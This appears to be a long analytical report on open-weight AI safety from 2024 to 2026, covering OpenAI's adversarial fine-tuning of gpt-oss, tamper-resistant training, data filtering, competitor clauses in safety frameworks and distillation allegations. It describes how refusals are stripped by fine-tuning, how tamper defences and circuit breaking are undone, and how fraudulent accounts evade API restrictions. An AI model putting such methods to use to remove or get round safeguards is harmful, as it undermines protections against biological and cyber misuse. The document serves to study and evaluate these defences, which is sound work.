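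Safety work has moved more slowly. A paper by Casper and 21 co-authors, including researchers from universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited and lists 16 unsolved technical problems. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks but refused none of the risky tasks in the evaluation. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

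GLM-5.2's failure to refuse is weak evidence about the speed of research, though. Refusal training methods have been public for years, so Zhipu's priorities may explain the result better than a shortage of safety findings. Counting products also favours capability, because customers are willing to pay for it.

For an individual project, open weights seem to make a bigger difference to some kinds of safety research than to a typical commercial product, even though companies have used them far more to build products. Without Kimi, Cursor could still have sold access to closed models or trained a smaller model of its own. Goodfire could not have trained sparse autoencoders on R1 without the model's weights, and it had no comparable access to o1.

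## Testing and protecting weights before release, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. Before releasing them, the company tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the weights. Other researchers were working on the harder problem of building a safeguard that would still work after someone downloaded and retrained the model.

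### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

Altman had promised an open model in March, about two months after DeepSeek released R1 openly. VentureBeat (2025) asked why a company with 700 million weekly ChatGPT users would release models that earned it nothing. OpenAI said it wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to run on "democratic rails" and presented open and closed models as complementary. In Germany, heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* interpreted the release as an attempt to stand up to Chinese competition.

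OpenAI also gave away fairly little. The larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of the smaller closed models OpenAI was selling, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) points out that the company kept its most valuable technology private. The timing and the talk of democratic rails fit the view that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers pushed OpenAI to release the models, but they don't prove it.

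OpenAI had planned to publish in July, but on 11 July Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated [retired]" (The Decoder, 2025).

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. This rate is a poor measure of the risk from a model anyone can retrain, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

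They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on graduate-level science questions.

Then they tried to make the model better at biology by training it to search the web while reasoning. They trained it on public biology tests, data that OpenAI had gathered with specialists, and laboratory protocols in which the model had to find mistakes that o3 had inserted. They added the protocols because the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes.

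The researchers compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the main biology results. OpenAI did not calculate all the expert scores in the same way.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against the open-weight models |
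|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice questions and lost to it on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues had used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used the release version, and there o3 came first on the multiple-choice questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a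 web browser.

The cyber training achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string of text. On professional-level challenges that the model had not trained on, its score rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI put that score three points below o3's. Five longer exercises required a complete attack on a simulated network, and no model solved any of them unaided.

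The model failed mostly because it waited on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking. More attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might manage that on a private copy of the software, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

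### How marginal risk entered the decision

OpenAI judged the release in two ways. The first was an absolute test from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3 below that level but was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched in July, as High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

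The other test was of marginal risk, meaning how much gpt-oss would add to the biological abilities of existing open models. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. During the testing, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not be a significant advance.

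OpenAI's document shows that two Chinese releases made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss. The company might have released the weights anyway, since the model had also passed the absolute test. But the case is an example of the rising baseline that Bengio and colleagues warned about six months later. Wallace and colleagues also saw this danger, and urged developers to consider absolute risk too.

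The conclusion that gpt-oss added little seems right on the evidence OpenAI had, with one exception. On the unpublished protocols, the test whose answers a model was least likely to have seen online, gpt-oss beat all three open rivals even before the malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues took this into account by saying that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

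OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival ones. This makes the marginal-risk finding more convincing, because fine-tuning would probably have made the rivals stronger and the gap smaller. The absolute test is a bigger concern because the team had fairly little training data and simple tools, and it never tried putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. A better attack might have drawn out more capability.

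### What outsiders made of the tests

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft and some private details to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. OpenAI wrote the unpublished-protocol test in response to this review.

OpenAI turned down three urgent requests from the reviewers. One was to rerun every test with software that generates several answers and picks the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from this. Another was to drop the published-protocol test from its risk threshold because the test was a poor match for real laboratory work. OpenAI kept the test because it had nothing else that measured the same skill.

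The third request was to measure how far an open model could help with tasks that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models almost never refused its test questions, so the comparison would reveal little. This is a fair answer, but it also shows a limit of the tests, which mostly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and scored a model's own answers rather than what a person could do with its help.

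Zhang makes a related complaint that developers doing misuse testing in general often leave it unclear whom they are worried about. Wallace and colleagues described their attacker's skills and budget better than most, but they simulated a well-funded technical team, while the High threshold concerns novices. Novices could still benefit from such a team's work if it removed the safeguards and posted the altered model for others to download.

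*AI openness*, an article on the OECD's website, reported that some outsiders feared the release of gpt-oss would speed up malicious uses of AI. But OpenAI had done more than its competitors. A week before the release, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for open releases and noted that Meta had published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. In 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a fine-tuning attack before release. By then gpt-oss-120b had passed three million downloads a month.

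### Tamper-resistant training

Refusals were easy to remove from Llama 2, so researchers looked for training methods that would make safeguards harder to undo. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed tampering attack resistance (TAR). During training, the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much of the unwanted ability returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats the process many times. A second training objective is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

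Papers on such defences often report that a safeguard withstood thousands of harmful training examples. The results tend to look worse when someone other than the inventors runs the attack. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods then last for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning at most. (In each step, the algorithm adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later studies tested TAR and both found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Xiangyu Qi, who had also led the 2023 work on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, led one of the studies. Casper worked on the other, so he had some stake in the argument, but Qi's team reached the same conclusion without him.

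The defender has to choose which attacks to rehearse, and a real attacker can choose others. Changing the learning rate, the data or the type of edit may be enough to defeat the defence. A deeper problem seems to be that training at this late stage mostly hides knowledge the model already has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples broke a leading method for making models "unlearn" dangerous facts.

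### Removing the knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* tested the simpler idea of keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote the paper.

Closely checking hundreds of millions of documents would take too much computing power, so the team filtered them in two stages. They first had a language model list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms and passed about 92% of them without further checks. A small classifier, meant to separate hazardous material from ordinary biology, checked the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that the team used for training.

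O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged. That was 8.4% of the main training set, including much harmless science.

They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The unfiltered model got about 50% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the result overstates what the model knew. The team therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a version of the test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. On that version the filtered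 models did no better than chance, and filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models' scores stayed low. The best alternative they tested was circuit breaking, a form of late training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as such late-training methods. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

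Ten thousand steps is a record, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily keep going. They think the data would be the main obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That is plausible for a lone amateur but less so for a state laboratory, which would have its own experts.

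Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defence the researchers tried worked when they both supplied the abstracts and fine-tuned the models.

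This matters because many AI products can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document has little need for a model to relay its contents. That is true of a single fact in one abstract, but less true of a long project that requires finding and combining many papers, where human experts do much better than novices. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject would also be bad at searching for information about it.

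The team also tried teaching the models false biology by having Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixing the results into the last phase of training. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The altered documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering appeared to work less well for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found no loss of biological ability in gpt-oss compared with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut. One likely reason is that the same fact tends to appear in several documents, so halving a dataset leaves many of its facts in place. This result is hard to compare with that of *Deep Ignorance* because developers rarely say how much data they removed.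 *Deep Ignorance* also used small text-only models that were weak for their size, so its numbers may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data works best on knowledge that is precise and appears in few places. If the papers reporting which mutation makes a particular virus spread through the air are removed, a model is unlikely to infer the answer, but it can still write software or summarise contracts. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on specific facts. In some studies, filtering out toxic text made models easier to trick.

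Hacking fits neither category neatly. A developer can leave articles on known exploits out of the training data, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skills as finding any other bug, and few customers would want a coding model that couldn't find bugs. The model can also often read the target's code, which gives it the material for an attack. Similarly, the filtered biology models answered correctly in the test that gave them the abstract.

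The gpt-oss results support the same conclusion. Training on hacking challenges added almost nothing, and the model mostly failed because it lacked persistence and skill with tools. If general ability limits how well a model can hack, then removing text about hacking shouldn't weaken it much, and each improvement in ordinary coding may make it a better attacker. Moonshot's removal of cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on the company's own test by less than ten points, is consistent with this. Casper and colleagues still treat filtering for cyber skills as an open question.

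### Which unsolved problems matter most

Casper and colleagues list 16 problems, of which the most important may be whether any safeguard in the weights can make misuse meaningfully harder. They note that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If no safeguard works, developers will have to rely on choosing which models to publish, and society will have to prepare for misuse of the published ones.

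That decision also depends on estimating the worst case. Most researchers test only fine-tuning, but users also merge models, delete parts of them or round their weights to fewer bits, and any of these can weaken a safeguard. Testing every combination would be far too expensive, and nobody yet knows which few attacks would represent the rest, so a developer can pass its own tests by choosing easy ones.

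A third problem is tracking models after release. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model was derived from another, but mapping the models on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. The methods are also less reliable for models derived from several others. Without such a map, it is hard to know how many people use an altered version or whether a safeguard had any effect.

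Developers reported little work on these questions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a tampering test, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders could not check.

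### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 sets out what a developer should do despite these gaps. Two Chinese organisations wrote it: Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, with five contributors, and Z.AI (Zhipu), with three. It is voluntary and covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier.

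Tse and colleagues mainly call for developers to set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. They argue that developers can test a closed model as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place, but should test an open model for what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. Whether the result is acceptable also depends on who could use the model, where, and how well society could cope with the harm.

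The framework asks for different measures at each stage:

- Before training, developers should filter hazardous data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. That gap tends to widen as models grow.
- Before release, they should attack the model by fine-tuning and other means, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing open and closed ones. They should test again after any major change to the data, training or tools.
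- After release, they should look for altered copies on public sites and share warnings, while hosting platforms take on some of the work of checking users.

The results place a model in one of three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full only if its likely altered versions are also acceptable. A yellow model should have restricted or staged access, such as through an API or downloads for approved researchers. A developer should suspend the release of a red model. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's delayed release of GLM-5.3 as an example of staging.

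The framework goes well beyond what most open developers had been reporting, and one of them helped write it. A few months earlier, SaferAI had found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky requests in its tests. But the framework leaves the hardest judgment to the developer. It recommends a "holistic judgment" rather than a score, so two companies could test the same model and put it in different zones. Each would have a commercial reason to choose the green one.

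The framework also matches the amount of testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier. It calls for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit if a release exceeds the best closed models, but only a simplified evaluation if it is well below them. This saves small developers a lot of work, but as the frontier advances, an open model could be well behind the best closed one and still be more dangerous than anything that was public a year earlier. The framework includes fixed red lines to catch such cases and calls for developers to review the cumulative trend. Both safeguards depend on testing thorough enough to reveal the danger, and models well below the frontier get only the simplified evaluation.

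## Safety commitments that depend on competitors, 2025 to early 2026

The framework Z.AI and Concordia AI wrote in November 2026 judges an open release partly by comparing it with closed models. Closed developers had already begun making their safety policies depend on what rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic had such provisions by early 2026, and Google DeepMind had one for part of 2025.

These policies consist mainly of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to add safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Zhang notes that nobody knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure, and competition is the most obvious source of that pressure.

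### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two danger levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

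The new policy also covers the possibility that another frontier developer will build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that this would raise the risk everyone faced and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If it could rigorously confirm that this had happened, it could lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, but only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
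- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI added the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety." Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that such a race was already speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone." Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology found it useful that companies share their thinking, but worried that they might downgrade risks just as AI systems came close to posing them.

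### If a rival published dangerous weights

The table applies OpenAI's policy to a hypothetical case. A developer publishes the weights of a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, while OpenAI offers a closed model with the same ability behind classifiers and account checks.

| Part of the policy | After the rival's release |
|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI's model is High in biology | No change, because OpenAI measures the help against tools available in 2021 |
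| Biology safeguards | OpenAI may lower them if it meets the conditions, but doesn't have to |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | No change, because the rival's model is dangerous only in biology |
| Disclosure | OpenAI must announce any adjustment it makes under the clause |
| Rule for Critical models | OpenAI must still halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Because risk is measured against a fixed 2021 baseline, OpenAI's model remains rated High however many dangerous models rivals publish. The safeguards required for a High model can still be reduced.

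OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival restrains it little when the rival's model can be downloaded, because OpenAI could keep that promise with a single classifier or the power to ban accounts. The promise would restrain OpenAI much more if the rival were a closed developer with decent safeguards of its own.

OpenAI would still have to judge the overall risk. It could argue that anyone ChatGPT turned away would use the open model instead. This is partly true, but a very large model needs expensive servers, and ChatGPT is easier to use for the novices that the High threshold concerns. Hosting companies would reduce both obstacles by selling access to the open model. A careful assessment might justify answering more borderline questions from biology students, but probably not removing the classifiers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the company's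 leaders would decide, with oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI would find it harder to use the clause to publish its own model's weights. It treats publication as a change that needs a new assessment. It would also have to show that its downloadable model was better protected than the rival's, and refusal training that users can remove would not be enough.

Goldman and Kahn understood the policy to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause mentions Critical systems, but it allows OpenAI to adjust safeguards and doesn't expressly lift the requirement to halt development. OpenAI had not yet written its safeguard standard for Critical models, so the clause's effect would depend largely on how strict that standard was.

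A rival's release could also affect a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group takes into account the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary review. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn that a rival's model had influenced the decision.

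### Google DeepMind's broader exception

On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem." If only one company protects its weights well, a thief can steal a similar model from another. In the framework it released that month, the company wrote that its adoption of the safety measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

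This gave Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause would give OpenAI two months later, because the passage did not require a dangerous release by a rival, a public announcement or safeguards better than the rival's. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* no longer included the sentence in that passage. The company still argued that some protections would work for society only if every relevant developer provided similar ones.

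In 2026, Google DeepMind kept the new wording in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. That version also set higher expectations for security against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. At least on paper, Google DeepMind was becoming stricter while Anthropic was giving itself more flexibility.

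### Anthropic gives up the implied pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would stop developing or releasing more dangerous models if it couldn't make them acceptably safe. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and separate measures that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers and access controls. Security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing the weights became a recommendation for the industry. According to Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic used to start from strict future requirements that it could relax if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do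 so or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
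| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, still included the appendix.

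An open-weight developer could end both commitments to delay. Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor would "soon" match its model if open-weight developers were only a few months behind. The commitment to match safer competitors applies only if all of them can show that the risk is contained. A single open-weight model of that ability would probably break this condition, because users could remove its safeguards.

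If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are also dangerous, it must explain this in a public risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires less explanation but, unlike Anthropic's rules for such a decision, requires the company to stay safer than the rival.

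### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

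Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the planned security. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

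Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, attributed it mainly to design flaws in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he had been pushing for the change for about a year. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached abilities that Anthropic's leaders thought fairly likely within two years. He saw no way to achieve this without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because the consequences of crossing one would be so serious, though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

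Competition is part of this explanation too. Karnofsky considered the old requirements unreasonable for a company acting alone, but thought slowing down might be right if everyone else did the same. He believed that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he didn't name, would see a pause as an opportunity.

Many readers thought Anthropic had gone back on its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one said Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when making career decisions, and a third pointed to the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. His essay accepts that Anthropic was responsible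 for the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to keeping a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honour. They still thought the change made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more about their risks. The critics have a good point about the practical effect, since Anthropic would have needed a reason to continue past a danger threshold under the old policy and now has to stop only in a special situation.

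### Meta's turn to a closed model

Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, while it was still giving away its best models. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the risk, and not to release a model that would significantly help such an attack. The word "uniquely" makes the first promise depend on competitors, since a model that only repeats what others already offer would not trigger it. OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its own criteria, which limit the risks it tracks most closely to "net new" ones.

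Mark Zuckerberg signalled a change in July 2025 when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark without its weights, but said it hoped to publish the weights of later versions.

Safety alone doesn't explain this well, because Meta published a version of Muse Spark later that year. Meta may also have decided that it finally had something worth keeping to itself, since Zuckerberg's 2024 case for openness assumed that competitors would soon match Llama.

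### What Chinese developers had published

By early 2026 the four main Chinese developers of open models had published some safety work, but none had a public policy like those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Developer | Safety material published by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Safety tests of R1, and a description of the filters on its own service |
| Moonshot | Results of adversarial testing in its report on Kimi K2 |
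| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight safety classifiers |
| Z.ai | A pledge at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a safety framework, but no framework of its own |

Most of this concerned the behaviour of a finished model or tools for filtering its answers. None of the four had publicly said what level of danger would make it withhold a model's weights. They may have had internal rules, but outsiders could not check them. If one of their models had reached High, OpenAI could easily have argued that the model lacked comparable safeguards.

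### Did open-weight competition loosen the commitments?

The idea of making safety promises depend on rivals is older than DeepSeek's success. METR recommended it in 2023, when Karnofsky was helping the nonprofit develop safety policies. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," as Williams and Freund point out. The October 2024 version, which came three months before DeepSeek released R1, allowed loosening if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

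R1 may have influenced OpenAI's clause, which OpenAI published less than three months later. OpenAI wrote about "a world of continual frontier AI proliferation" and the growing number of companies building advanced models. But it also wrote that even its own best models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe biological or cyber risks. R1 only roughly matched o1, so by OpenAI's standards it was not the kind of dangerous release the clause describes. OpenAI was preparing for a future rival, open or closed.

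In February 2026, Anthropic had more immediate reason to worry about closed rivals than about open-weight ones. OpenAI and Google were its main competitors at the frontier, while open-weight models trailed by about four months on average that year. If Anthropic had paused alone, closed competitors would have been the first to benefit. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

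If the closed companies agreed to pause together, open-weight developers could keep working and might catch up within months, unless they joined the agreement or depended heavily on new closed models to make progress. Open-weight competition therefore limits how long a joint pause could last, but rivalry among closed developers better explains why none of them wanted to stop first.

Some of the loosening had little to do with competitors. OpenAI stopped treating mass persuasion as one of its main tracked risks because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he welcomed the update overall.

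Companies also added safeguards while they weakened promises about the future. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 and kept them in place when it rewrote the policy. That July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. Anthropic's account is good evidence that competition weakened its commitment to pause, but there is little sign that competition had led these companies to remove existing safeguards by early 2026.

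New laws may make it harder to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for what competitors have done. But OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, as the foundation of its approach.

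## Distillation and the attempts to stop it, 2025 to 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were revising their safety policies to account for rivals' behaviour, they were also trying to stop rivals from distilling their models. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss:

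loss = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) ÷ q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is about 0.37, and reducing it teaches the student how plausible each wrong answer is as well as which answer is right.

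An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher picked. The student then trains on that text as if a person had written it, with a simpler loss:

loss = −ln q(chosen token)

If the teacher picks Canberra, the loss is 0.69. The teacher picks Sydney about one time in 12, and that example pushes the student the wrong way. Over enough samples the two losses push the student in the same direction, but the customer needs many answers to learn what one full set of probabilities would show.

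Epoch AI points out that calling the second method distillation stretches the original term. The survey *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) says the accusations described below stretch it too. The difference between the two methods matters because anyone who downloads an open model's weights can calculate all of its probabilities, while a closed developer can limit outsiders to text.

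A model can still learn a great deal from text that includes the work behind an answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the reasoning may run to thousands of tokens that show which approach to try and when to check for mistakes. An agent's transcript records which file it opened, the test results and how it fixed the error. DeepSeek had already shown the value of such data by distilling R1 into small Qwen and Llama models.

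Distillation doesn't transfer everything from teacher to student. A small student can't store all the knowledge in a large teacher, and Epoch AI thinks developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning. Distillation also doesn't copy classifiers and account bans, because they operate outside the teacher model. A student may learn some refusals, as the Berkeley group found in 2023, but only if its training data contains them. Anthropic says, without giving figures, that distilled models can gain dangerous biology or cyber abilities even from exchanges that contain little about either subject.

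### The allegations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it knew of Chinese groups trying to replicate American models through distillation. OpenAI was still reviewing whether DeepSeek had done this, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. Naveen Rao of Databricks, an American data company, called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to carmakers taking apart each other's engines.

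OpenAI was more specific in February 2026, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token estimates in the table assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI took from Nathan Lambert.

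| Company | Exchanges | Rough number of tokens | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
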